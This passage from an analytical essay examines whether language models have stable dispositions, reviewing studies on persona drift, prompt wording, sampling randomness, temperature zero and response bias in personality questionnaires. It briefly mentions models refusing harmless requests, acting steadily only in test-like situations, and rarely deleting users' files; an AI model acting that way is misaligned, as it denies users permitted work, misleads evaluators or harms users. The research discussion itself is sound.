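Beckmann and Butlin found direct evidence that an instance's history can maintain its persona. They took a conversation in which a model, Qwen 3 32B, had drifted into the persona of a conscious being. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored results from the model's own earlier turns towards the Assistant persona, without changing a word of the conversation, and the model called itself a "language model" all ten times. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and it involved one model,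 but it suggests that instances with different histories can differ in more than the topic they are discussing.

In an ordinary chatbot, such differences end with the conversation. They could last much longer in an assistant that saves notes and reads them at the start of each conversation. Two assistants with identical weights might begin alike, record different early experiences, and have different habits months later. This would closely resemble the mollies' development, except that someone could delete one assistant's notes or copy them into the other.

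Whether those habits belong to the individual depends on which candidate we treat as the individual. If it is the weights, saved notes are part of its environment, and consistent differences that come from the notes are pseudo-repeatability, like the boldness of animals that live on a rich patch of land. The same differences are genuine if the individual is the assistant together with its memory. If two assistants differ in both weights and notes, a tester could swap their notes and see which habits move with the notes.

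### How much the persona matters

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a difference in behaviour comes from the model and how much from the prompt. It combined five models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3) with five prompts: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The 25 combinations answered questions and then judged one another's answers against a written set of values, without knowing which combination had produced them. Judgements from combinations that scored well counted for more in the final scores.

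The persona in the prompt explained 79 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the model explained the other 21 per cent. Chang and colleagues conclude that models have meaningful dispositions that persist across prompts.

The finding supports them, but the percentages depend on the choice of prompts, just as repeatability depends on which animals a biologist studies. If the prompts had shifted the scores half as far, the variance from personas would have been a quarter as large, and the same five models would have accounted for 21 / (21 + 79/4), or about 52 per cent, of the total variance. The two published shares also add to 100 per cent, which leaves no separate share for cases where one model responds unusually to one prompt. If the models' share includes such cases, the part that persists across prompts is smaller than 21 per cent.

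*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, November 2026) suggests that prompts affect some answers much more than others. The researchers treated eight models from six companies as subjects and gave each model two questionnaires, ten times each. One had 18 items on what psychologists call primal world beliefs, which are beliefs about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The other had 42 questions on topics such as human nature, morality and authority. Every question went to a fresh instance with no memory of earlier answers, so each subject was in effect a model's weights.

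On the second questionnaire, the same model's answers differed between two rounds on 13 per cent of the questions on average, compared with 22 per cent for two different models. So the models had distinguishable views, though some were much more consistent than others. Claude Opus 5's answers changed between rounds on 5 per cent of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Flash's on 21 per cent, which is close to the average difference between two models.

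The team then gave the models one-sentence roles: an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, and a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. These roles barely affected the primal beliefs. They had more effect on the other questionnaire, where the philosopher role moved models towards the view that reality is spiritual, and both accountant roles moved them towards a human-centred view of nature. The dishonest accountant role changed the most answers.

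Both sets of answers changed after two instances of the same model exchanged 60 messages on whatever they liked. The models then rated the world as better, safer, more enticing and more alive, but their ranking relative to one another stayed largely the same, as the fruit flies' did when the temperature rose.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that primal beliefs behave more like stable dispositions than the other views do. That may be right, but the one-sentence roles were a weak test of it. Telling a model that it is a tax accountant gives it little reason to change its rating of how safe the world is. A more relevant 171-word prompt, about mindfulness and "boundless care", did raise the models' ratings of how safe and alive the world is. Showing that primal beliefs are unusually stable would require prompts that are as relevant to them as to the other views.

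### A small and closely related population

These studies compare five or eight models, which is very few for measuring consistency. Chang and colleagues also rated their five models for kindness on three sets of prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all three, but Grok 4 rose from fourth on questions from Reddit to second on prompts that volunteers had written for chatbots, while GPT 4.1 fell from third to last.

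The published ratings imply a correlation of 0.76 between the Reddit questions and a set of moral dilemmas, and 0.44 between the Reddit questions and the volunteers' prompts. Although 0.76 is a high correlation, it comes from only five models. Its usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.98, so the data are compatible with strong rank-order consistency or with none. By comparison, the interval for a correlation of 0.8 among 400 fruit flies would run from 0.76 to 0.83.

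Adding more models helps less than adding more flies would, because models are not independent. Lopez-Sola and colleagues point out that the eight models they tested share training text and have had broadly similar post-training, and that developers train some models on the output of others. Two of the eight are from Anthropic and two are from OpenAI, and models from the same developer are likely to resemble each other even more.

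Statisticians can express the cost of this as an effective sample size. If n models have scores that correlate at ρ because of their shared background, their average is as informative about AI systems in general as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With eight models and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 8 / 4.5, or about 1.8. With 56 models, the number that Meyer and colleagues tested, it would still be just under 2.

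Shared training can also give models shared dispositions, which repeatability cannot detect. For 53 of the 119 possible positions on the second questionnaire, either all eight models always chose the position or none ever did. Finding the source of such agreement requires models that differ in a known way. Lopez-Sola and colleagues made one such comparison, using Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training. The earlier version rated the world about as good, safe and alive as people do, while the later one gave lower ratings on all three, close to those of the other models. This suggests that post-training caused some of the resemblance, but with only one pair of models they could not tell which part of post-training was responsible.

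## How sampling randomness and prompt wording obscure a disposition

Even a tester with hundreds of unrelated models would have to find out how each one behaves, and one answer is a poor guide to that. A model's answers may differ when the tester rephrases a question, or even when the tester repeats it exactly, because the software samples the output randomly. Either effect can make a model with a lasting tendency look as if it had none. Taking more samples reduces the effect of randomness but not of wording.

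### A steady probability behind contradictory answers

Suppose a model answers yes to a question about 70 per cent of the time, both in 1,000 trials one month and in 1,000 trials the next. Its probability of saying yes has changed little, if at all. Yet two fresh instances will contradict each other with a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 42 per cent, and a tester who expects a consistent model to repeat itself will conclude that this one has no settled tendency.

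If a model says yes to a question 70 per cent of the time, 20 runs could easily produce anything from 10 to 18 yeses. This scatter is noise to someone estimating the rate, but the rate itself is part of the disposition. A model that always says yes has the same most common answer but a different disposition. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues along these lines, treating variability as a property of the system that deterministic output conceals. This seems right for rare but serious behaviour, such as deleting a user's files once in a thousand tasks.

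The 20 repeated questionnaires in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* show how much sampling can matter. The table gives each model's average score out of 5, with the standard deviation across repetitions in brackets.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 (0.12) | 4.12 (0.32) | 4.69 (0.16) |
| Extraversion | 3.78 (0.11) | 3.15 (0.28) | 3.10 (0.37) |
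| Agreeableness | 4.24 (0.13) | 4.27 (0.32) | 4.27 (0.18) |

These figures imply a repeatability of about 0.71 for conscientiousness and 0.65 for extraversion, both high by the standards of animal behaviour. Repeatability for agreeableness is zero because all three models score about the same, and the differences between their averages are no larger than sampling would produce. A tester could reliably identify GPT-5 by its conscientiousness, but its agreeableness score would not help, even though it is just as steady. The exact values mean little with only three models from one company, and they apply only to repeated runs of a single prompt wording.

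### What temperature zero hides

Many testers avoid sampling by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the token with the highest score. This doesn't change the scores, but a model that says yes 70 per cent of the time when sampled now says it every time, as would a model at 51 or 99 per cent. All three look perfectly consistent, so the tester can no longer tell a firm tendency from a near tie.

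Testing at temperature zero can exaggerate the effect of wording. If rephrasing a question lowers the probability of yes from 51 to 49 per cent, a tester who samples will hardly notice, but at temperature zero the answer changes from always yes to always no. Temperature zero can also hide a large effect. If the probability drops from 95 to 55 per cent, the answer is still always yes and the tester sees no change. Much of the evidence on rewording comes from tests at temperature zero, so it partly measures how often models are almost equally likely to give either answer.

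The setting also does not guarantee identical output. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a computer that kept three significant digits and added 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would get 100, because it would round back down to 100 after adding each 0.4. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101.

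*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that rounding is only part of the explanation, because a computer that repeats the same additions in the same order makes the same errors. The order can change with the size of the batch, the group of requests from different users that a server processes together. A tester's results may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time. Engineers have written software that gives the same result whatever the batch, and according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the systems that serve models to users have begun to include it.

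These errors matter most when no next token is close to certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several kinds of processor, batch sizes and models. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. The size of the errors also depends on the format in which the computer stores numbers. In the tests in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), probabilities fluctuated several times as much in one common 16-bit format as in another that keeps more digits. Once a single token differs, the model continues from different text, so a tiny error early in a long answer can change the conclusion.

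### Separating wording from sampling

Testers can measure the two effects separately by sampling each wording many times. Suppose that someone puts one question to a model in four wordings, with 50 samples of each, and that the share of yes answers (to the nearest 0.05) is 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.45. The average is 0.75, and the variance between wordings is

(0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.30²) / 3 = 0.042

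Some variance would appear even if the wording made no difference, because 50 samples never give an exact rate. For a true rate p, sampling contributes

p(1 − p) / 50

which comes to 0.0018, 0.0026, 0.0032 and 0.0050 for the four wordings, or about 0.003 on average. Subtracting this from 0.042 leaves 0.039, so wording is responsible for more than 90 per cent of the variance between the four rates.

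Wording explains only a fifth of the variation in single answers, not 90 per cent. When someone asks once, in one of the four wordings chosen at random, the yes-or-no answer has a variance of about 0.19, and the other four fifths of that variance come from random sampling of the answer.

Without the odd wording, the variance between the other three rates is 0.0025, which is exactly what we would expect from sampling alone. So there is no evidence that this model is sensitive to wording in general, only that it responds unusually to one phrasing. A sensible next step is to check whether that phrasing really means the same as the others.

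At temperature zero, the tester would have seen yes, yes, yes and no. Those answers have a variance of 0.25, six times that of the rates. The result would look like a complete reversal, even though the model had gone from mostly yes to nearly undecided.

The calculation also affects how to divide samples among wordings. If the four wordings are typical of the ways people might ask, the overall average of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.10. Taking ten times as many samples of the same four wordings barely reduces that error. Spreading the original 200 samples over 40 wordings, with five samples of each, would reduce it to about 0.04.

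Real tests, mostly of LLM judges (language models that score the output of other AI systems), show a similar pattern. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that the scores of one judge, Qwen3-32B, varied by at most 0.6 percentage points across three temperatures on 3,771 cases, while changing the structure of the prompt shifted judging scores by more than 5 points. With a different judge scoring a different model's output, however, the effect of format changed in size and, for hard questions, in direction. *AgentJudgeBench* withdrew its earlier claim that format matters this much everywhere.

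*The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) compared two prompts it treated as equivalent, running each 20 times on each of ten questions. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was the same under both prompts on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on seven. Some of the disagreement may come from sampling randomness rather than wording. If a model is equally likely to give either verdict on a question, the majority verdicts from two sets of 20 runs will differ about half the time even when the prompt is identical, and the inconsistency was in fact worst on borderline questions. One prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the two were not quite equivalent.

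### Questionnaires under rewording

A judge's verdict is about something outside the judge, but answers to a personality questionnaire are about the model itself. Researchers have tested these questionnaires much more stringently for the effects of wording and layout.

The largest test suite is PERSIST, presented by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025). It is built from two standard questionnaires, one with 44 statements about the Big Five personality traits and one with 27 about the "dark triad" of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The models rated how well each statement applied to them on a scale from 1 to 5. The main experiments tested 23 models with public weights, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, at temperature zero.

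The team first shuffled the order of the statements 250 times. Each model answered them one by one in a single conversation, so shuffling changed the text that came before each statement. Larger models gave steadier answers, but even the largest had standard deviations above 0.3 on a single question.

Tosato and colleagues call this substantial instability, but even a model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3. Each Big Five score averages at least eight statements, so if the fluctuations were independent, the score would vary by only about 0.1. People's agreeableness scores vary by about seven times as much. With variation of this size, a tester could still tell a highly agreeable respondent from a disagreeable one, but could not reliably rank GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 on agreeableness, since their averages lie within 0.03 of each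 other. The fluctuations probably aren't fully independent, though, because the same earlier text can affect many answers at once.

To test the effect of rewording, the researchers had a language model write 100 paraphrases of every statement, which two of the researchers checked. Compared with shuffling alone, paraphrasing made no significant difference to variability in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion weights, but increased it in the four larger ones. One would expect the opposite if sensitivity to wording were a defect that diminished as models got larger. Perhaps the larger models are better at detecting small differences in meaning between paraphrases.

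When the conversation history included their earlier answers, the smaller models varied much more and the four larger models varied less. Tosato and colleagues report both results as highly significant, but their test could not give such a result from four data points, so they must have counted something other than whole models, presumably individual questions. The finding therefore covers many questions but only four larger models, which makes it weaker evidence about large models in general.

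Another experiment compared models with and without written reasoning before each answer. It included the newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and ran at a temperature of 0.6. Reasoning made the answers more variable, but most of the models whose certainty could be compared became more certain of each answer as they gave it. Both can happen if a model reasons in half of its runs that it always checks its work, and in the other half that it has no lasting habits. The reasoning nearly settles the rating before the model gives it, at 5 in some runs and 3 in others. The probability of the final token is then close to 1 in every run, and someone who looked only at that probability would think the model had a firm view.

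Tosato and colleagues infer from these results that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour, but the results don't support so strong a conclusion. Larger models varied less, and conversation history made their answers more consistent, which is hard to reconcile with a limit built into the architecture. The team does caution, though, that larger models also gave more extreme answers. Scores near the end of a response scale have less room to vary, so some of the larger models' apparent stability may be an effect of the response scale.

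Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, separated the sources of variation more finely. Seven models rated 120 statements about themselves on a five-point scale from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". For each kind of change, the team ran the questionnaire three times and counted the statements that received the same score every time. The table shows the results at temperature zero, with each statement presented without the model's earlier answers. Random answers would match on 4 per cent of statements.

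| Model | Nothing changed | Statements reworded | Options reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 72% | 12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 54% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 58% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 28% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 55% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 54% | 54% |

All of these models are now obsolete, so the figures don't describe current ones, but they still show why repeating a prompt is a weak test. Claude 3.5 Haiku always gave the same answer when the wording stayed the same, but when the wording changed, it kept the same answer on barely a quarter of the statements. The two GPT models gave inconsistent answers to 13 and 16 per cent of statements even with identical wording and a temperature of zero, so some of the variation that appeared when the team reworded the statements would have occurred anyway.

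Exact agreement is a strict standard, because even a move from "Very Accurate" to "Moderately Accurate" counts as a failure. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, two runs with reworded statements differed by an average of only 0.38 points on the five-point scale. For Claude 3.5 Haiku with reordered options, the average difference was 1.04 points, compared with the 1.6 expected from random answers.

The choice of measure may also explain why earlier work reached a milder conclusion, since a trait's average score can stay stable while many of the individual answers change. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, tracked GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores from September 2023 to January 2024. Sandhan and colleagues cite this line of work as finding the scores largely robust to changes in the prompt.

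When the models could see their earlier answers, most became more consistent. The agreement between GPT-4 Turbo's answers when the options were reordered doubled, from 45 to 91 per cent. To find the source of the extra consistency, Sandhan and colleagues falsified the conversation so that every earlier answer was the middle option, which the models normally chose only two or three times in 120. The two GPT models then chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. For those two, agreement between answers in one conversation shows mainly that the model copies its earlier answers, rather than that it has a stable disposition. Sandhan and colleagues attribute the GPT models' resistance to an intrinsic personality, but the resistance shows only that something besides the earlier answers affected their choices.

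### No trait, or a bad test?

Some researchers deny that language models have traits because the models' answers change with the wording of the prompt. The Tianjin University study, for example, called the models' personality "input-driven". Other researchers suspect that the tests are at fault, since an unreliable questionnaire gives varying results even when what it is supposed to measure stays the same.

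The clearest evidence that the tests are at fault comes from tasks with right answers. Testers often score these tasks with a simple program that searches the model's reply for an answer in a fixed form. A different prompt can lead a model to give a correct answer in a form the program fails to recognise, which lowers the score. *Flaw or Artifact* (2025) replaced these programs with an LLM judge that reads the reply. On a set of science questions, the average correlation between the rankings of open-weight models under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92, which means the models stayed in nearly the same order when the prompt changed.

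*JudgeSense* (2026) responds that an LLM judge is also a language model and is itself sensitive to prompts, so using one may move the problem instead of solving it. The warning is fair, but it doesn't overturn the result, because *Flaw or Artifact* reports similarly low sensitivity with carefully designed scoring programs that used no judge.

It is unclear how far the result carries over to personality. Knowing that copper conducts electricity is different from being agreeable, and a model could be consistent in one but not the other. Scoring errors also cannot explain the findings of Tosato and colleagues. The models they tested had to reply with a single digit, and no run in the paraphrasing experiment contained an invalid answer. Any fault in the questionnaires must therefore lie in something other than scoring.

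Rewording is one likely source of apparent inconsistency. Sandhan and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand, yet "Worry about things" became "Have anxiety about situations", and the reworded options for "Strongly agree" included "Perfectly Compatible". Many people who worry would deny having anxiety, so a model that accepted the original statement and rejected the new one might be responding to the difference in meaning. Studies that use paraphrases like these will count some changes of meaning as failures of consistency.

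The response format can also obscure a disposition. Reordering the options doesn't change the statement or what any option means, but it reduced agreement more than rewording did in six of the seven models and by the same amount in the seventh. This suggests that many answers depended on an option's position or letter, a form of response bias. Ordinary conversation has no lettered options, so this particular inconsistency would not appear there.

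A third suspicion is that statements written for people make no sense to a language model. Zierahn (2026), in *Personality Without Persons*, argues that human frameworks describe models misleadingly and that researchers should develop new ones for models. Tosato and colleagues tried a simple version of this by adapting the statements, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers were just as variable, and the models were less certain of them.

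For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 statements from scratch about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered the questionnaire 30 times. The statements formed five groups, and answers within each group were highly consistent (a reliability of at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect). This is hard to reconcile with the claim that wording outweighs everything else, because each group contains many differently worded statements. However, the answers are self-descriptions, and Contreras found a gap between what the models reported and how they behaved.

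Flaws in the tests therefore explain some of the apparent inconsistency. It is unclear how much would remain with better tests, because researchers have mostly fixed one flaw at a time. A better experiment would use rewordings that people independently judge to mean the same, sample each one many times at an ordinary temperature, measure what the model does in conversation instead of which option it picks, and then subtract the sampling variance as in the example of the four wordings. If the variance between wordings were still large, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

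### Why rewording counts for more than a new situation

Some studies change the situation but keep the questions the same. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks before and after telling them about a new circumstance. An agent framework is software that wraps a model in further instructions and lets it carry out tasks in steps. The circumstances were six places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as marriage or losing a job. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer current.

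When the prompt mentioned no personal circumstance, the scores hardly varied over five trials, but they changed considerably when it mentioned a divorce. GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points on a scale with a maximum of 60, its agreeableness fell by 5.6, and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Yu and colleagues describe even larger changes in Claude Sonnet 4, but their summary table gives Claude one of the smallest effects of divorce, so the result for that model is unclear. Their finding that models overreact compared with people is also doubtful, since the human figures come from other studies that used different methods.

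GPT-4o-mini's reaction hardly counts against its having a stable disposition. The prompt told it that it had been through a divorce and instructed it to take this into account. People who have just divorced may well describe themselves as more anxious and less outgoing, so a model playing such a person has a reason to answer differently. If it reacts the same way each time, that is an if-then profile. The experiment mainly shows how the model portrays someone in that position.

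The results for the two agent frameworks are more troubling. Both frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini. In new locations, conscientiousness typically fell by about 2 points when GPT-4o-mini ran on its own, but by nearly 20 in AutoGen, one of the frameworks. A change of location, such as being in a vehicle, is no reason to be less conscientious. Because the weights were identical, the larger drop in AutoGen must come from what the framework added to the model.

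A change in advice after a rewording is stronger evidence against a disposition than a change after new circumstances, because a rewording gives the model nothing new to respond to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious model would change its advice in 50 per cent of cases when someone's finances change, and that a model that merely reacts to phrases would do so in 40 per cent. Seeing the advice change then multiplies the odds that the model is cautious by only 50/40, or 1.25. Now suppose that after a rewording the cautious model would change its advice in 5 per cent of cases and the phrase-reacting model again in 40 per cent. Seeing a change then divides the odds by eight. Any realistic numbers would show the same pattern, because a cautious model should give stable advice under rewording but not necessarily in new situations.

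Adding more if-then conditions to a model's profile doesn't show that it has the trait. A model that reliably warns people who ask "Should I?" and encourages those who ask "Is it a good idea?" has a kind of disposition, but it isn't caution, just as a fixed response to the word "savings" isn't. The disposition is also of little use for prediction, because people can phrase a question in countless ways and the tester would have to learn the model's response to each.

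Prompt wording can also hide a model's caution, since a question that demands a one-word answer leaves no room for a warning. Researchers can test for this by removing that demand and checking whether the warnings return.

The size of the change also matters. In the example of the four wordings, a model whose rate falls from 0.90 to 0.80 still has much the same tendency, and it would be unreasonable to deny that it has a disposition because of that drop. Phrasing affects people too. The case against the trait becomes serious when ordinary rewordings often reverse what the model usually does.

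### When the language changes

A good translation of a prompt keeps its meaning, so it is a rewording. But a question in Chinese also gives some information about who is asking, which might be a reason to answer differently.

*Cultural bias or universal traits?*, a 2026 study in Royal Society Open Science, gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to five chatbots in English and Chinese. The chatbots, all from 2025 or earlier, were ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 from the Chinese company Baidu, and Le Chat from the French company Mistral, which was also tested in French. According to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, the researchers, from China's University of Science and Technology, repeated every test 30 times and found that language alone can considerably affect which traits the answers reflect. Thirty repetitions are enough to rule out sampling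 as the cause of a sizeable difference, but they can't show whether the models were responding to the language, the user's likely culture, or slight differences in meaning between the versions of the questionnaire.

Language can affect a chatbot's manner as well as its test scores. Tran (2026), in *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, reports a study that found Claude's Arabic responses were warmer and more politely phrased.

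*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express* (2026) comes closer to separating language from culture, and it used newer models. The researchers asked GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini for advice on ten personal dilemmas about matters such as marriage and authority at work. They varied the country the user claimed to come from (ten countries) and the language (seven). They rated how far each of the 840 replies favoured the individual's wishes over the demands of family or community.

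All three models adjusted their advice considerably to the stated country, which changes the user's situation and is arguably a reason to answer differently. Changing the language had no such consistent effect. When the user wrote in the local language, Claude's advice shifted further towards family and community, Gemini's shifted towards the individual, and GPT-5.4's didn't change. If writing in Hindi were a good reason to give more weight to the family, Gemini's advice shifted in the wrong direction. The researchers used Google Translate, which may have altered some of the dilemmas, but faulty translation wouldn't by itself explain why two models shifted in opposite directions. GPT-5.4's advice depended on the user's stated circumstances and not on the language, as one would expect from a model with a stable disposition to tailor its advice.

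## When consistent answers do not reflect a trait

Sampling and wording can make a model with a lasting tendency look erratic. But a model can also give the same answers month after month, and differ reliably from other models, for reasons that have little to do with the trait a tester wants to measure. It may favour high numbers on any scale, or repeat what it has learned about AI assistants in general. It may also behave steadily only in situations that look like tests.

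### Separating a trait from a response bias

Suppose a neuroticism questionnaire consists of statements like "I worry about things", and a model rates them all 4 on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The model may be describing itself as a worrier, or it may give a 4 to almost any statement. A tester can find out which by adding reverse-keyed items, such as "I keep my cool", on which agreeing indicates less of the trait. A model that is describing itself as a worrier will disagree with these, while one with a response bias towards the upper end of the scale will agree with them too.

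Meyer and colleagues express this as a formula for a single answer, x:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ (theta) is the respondent's trait, b is its response bias and ε is random noise. The keying, k, is +1 for an ordinary, forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Leaving out the noise, the formula gives θ + b for a forward-keyed item and 2m − θ + b for a reverse-keyed one. A stronger trait therefore raises one answer and lowers the other, while a stronger bias raises both. If F is the average answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed ones, the estimates are

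trait = m + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

For example, two models might answer on a five-point scale, where the midpoint m is 3. The first averages 4.0 on forward-keyed items and 3.6 on reverse-keyed ones. Its trait score is 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2, barely above the midpoint, and its bias is 3.8 − 3 = 0.8. The second averages 4.0 and 2.0, so its trait score is 4.0 and its bias is zero.

A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would have given both models a score of 4.0. One with only reverse-keyed items, which testers score by subtracting each answer from 6, would have given the first model 2.4 and the second 4.0. The first model would therefore have looked anxious or calm depending on which items the questionnaire used.

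The same problem arises when a tester observes choices instead of asking for ratings. If the choice is between a safe lottery and a risky one, and the risky one is always option B, a model that simply favours the letter B will appear to prefer risk. The tester therefore has to make the risky lottery option A in about half of the problems.

### What 56 models' answers depended on

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a Big Five questionnaire with 300 items, which has a fairly even mix of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for each trait. They compared the results with those of 20,993 people. To find out what made respondents differ, they correlated the two averages, F and R, across respondents. If σ²θ is the variance of the trait and σ²b the variance of the bias, and there are enough items for noise to be negligible, the correlation is

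ρ = (σ²b − σ²θ) / (σ²b + σ²θ)

The correlation ρ is negative when people or models differ mainly in the trait, and positive when they differ mainly in bias. Bias accounts for (1 + ρ) / 2 of the variation.

Among people, the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits, so bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation. Among models, it was between +0.61 and +0.81, so bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent. Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 statements. Without those five, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74, so bias accounted for about 78 to 87 per cent.

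Within one type of test, this bias was stable for each model in both direction and size, though it was less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. It doesn't look like a wish to please, since some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing. So something lasting in each model does explain its answers, as the first premise of the argument from consistency requires. A biologist who calculated repeatability from such answers might well get a high figure, but the lasting property behind it would be this bias rather than neuroticism or agreeableness.

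Bias can also make a test look more reliable than it is. Psychologists commonly judge a questionnaire by its internal consistency, which is high when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, calculated from the number of items and their average correlation using the Spearman-Brown formula. Meyer and colleagues calculated the average correlation for 29 instruments (the five Big Five scales and 24 measures of risk-taking). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' average was 0.61 and alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and on one behavioural task alpha was −0.52.

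The collapse occurs because reverse-scoring turns many of the correlations between items negative. Ten items make 45 pairs. If all ten are forward-keyed and every pair correlates at 0.61, alpha is 0.94. Now suppose that five are reverse-keyed and that the models differ only in bias. After the tester reverses the scores on those five items, the 20 pairs with the same keying still correlate at 0.61, but the 25 pairs with opposite keying correlate at −0.61, whereas a real trait would have kept them positive. With bias alone, the average correlation is (20 − 25) / 45 × 0.61, or about −0.07.

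Across the 29 instruments, the higher the share of reverse-keyed items, the less consistent the models appeared, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. The pattern held when the team let models see the preceding items, reversed the order of the answer options, or analysed the smaller and larger models separately. Dropping the reverse-keyed personality items that contain a negation made almost no difference, so the pattern was not caused by models misreading the word "not".

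The behavioural tasks did no better than the questionnaires, so observing a model's choices may not avoid the problem. However, one of the tasks is ambiguous because the position of the options varied with whether the gambles involved gains or losses. People often avoid risks when choosing between gains but take them when choosing between losses. A model that did the same would have looked biased by the position of the options when it was responding to the gamble.

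### How far the result reaches

The range of 81 to 90 per cent comes mostly from small, freely available models. Of the 56 models, 46 were open-weight (anyone can download their weights) and had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary, like those behind the best-known chatbots, and the team tested these in April and May 2026. On an index of average bias, the open-weight models averaged 0.48 and the proprietary ones 0.23, compared with 0.09 for the average person. The proprietary models were no more biased than the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to give a reliable percentage for proprietary models alone, but their forward and reverse averages correlated positively, so bias probably explained more than half of the differences among them too.

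These findings describe how models answer by default, at temperature zero and with no persona beyond an instruction to act as a respondent and give one of the permitted answers. Meyer and colleagues think it implausible that sampling at a higher temperature would substantially change such large effects, but they did not test this.

Some of the bias may arise because the instruments were made for people and include items that make little sense to a language model. This can't explain all of it, because a choice between two lotteries makes sense in text, yet average bias was higher on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality questionnaire (0.30). Meyer and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the models' training text contained more about personality tests.

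Even if every figure is right, the models may still have the trait. The percentages break down the differences between models, so, like repeatability, they can't reveal a trait that all 56 share equally.

The individual estimates are more relevant. Most models came out near the midpoint on every trait, which seems less favourable to traits, but a scale with fixed ends partly forces this result. On a five-point scale, the bias and the trait's distance from 3 can't add up to more than 2. A model that answers 5 to everything has a bias of 2, so its trait estimate must be exactly 3, whatever the model is like in conversation. An estimate near 3 therefore means only that the questionnaire failed to measure the trait if the model is heavily biased, but if the model has little bias, it is better evidence that the model doesn't describe itself as having much of the trait or its opposite.

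The study therefore casts serious doubt on published personality profiles, but less on the idea that models have dispositions. It suggests reversing the answer scale on half of the items, an easy improvement that nobody seems to have tried.

### Differences that remain after removing bias

In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) looked for differences between models other than bias. They had ten open-weight models rate 107,083 words on 14 scales, most taken from studies in which people rated words. The scales included how exciting a word is, how funny it is, how much one experiences its meaning through taste, and how masculine or feminine it seems. Each model rated each word five times on each scale at a temperature of 1, which produced 74.9 million ratings.

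They treated each rating as a sum of separate parts:

yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

This is the rating of word i by model j on repetition k. Here μ is the overall average, τ is the consensus about the word, and β is the model's bias, its tendency to rate all words high or low. Idiosyncrasy, ι, is what is peculiar to this model's rating of this word, and ε is random variation between repetitions.

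Suppose that two models rate "nurse" and "bridge" from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine). The first model rates "nurse" 2 and "bridge" 4, and the second rates both 4. The overall average is 3.5. The ratings for "nurse" average 3, which is 0.5 below the overall average, and so do the first model's ratings. Based on these averages alone, we would expect the first model to rate "nurse" at 3.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.5. Its actual rating is 2, and the remaining difference of −0.5 is its idiosyncrasy, provided that the difference recurs when the model repeats the rating.

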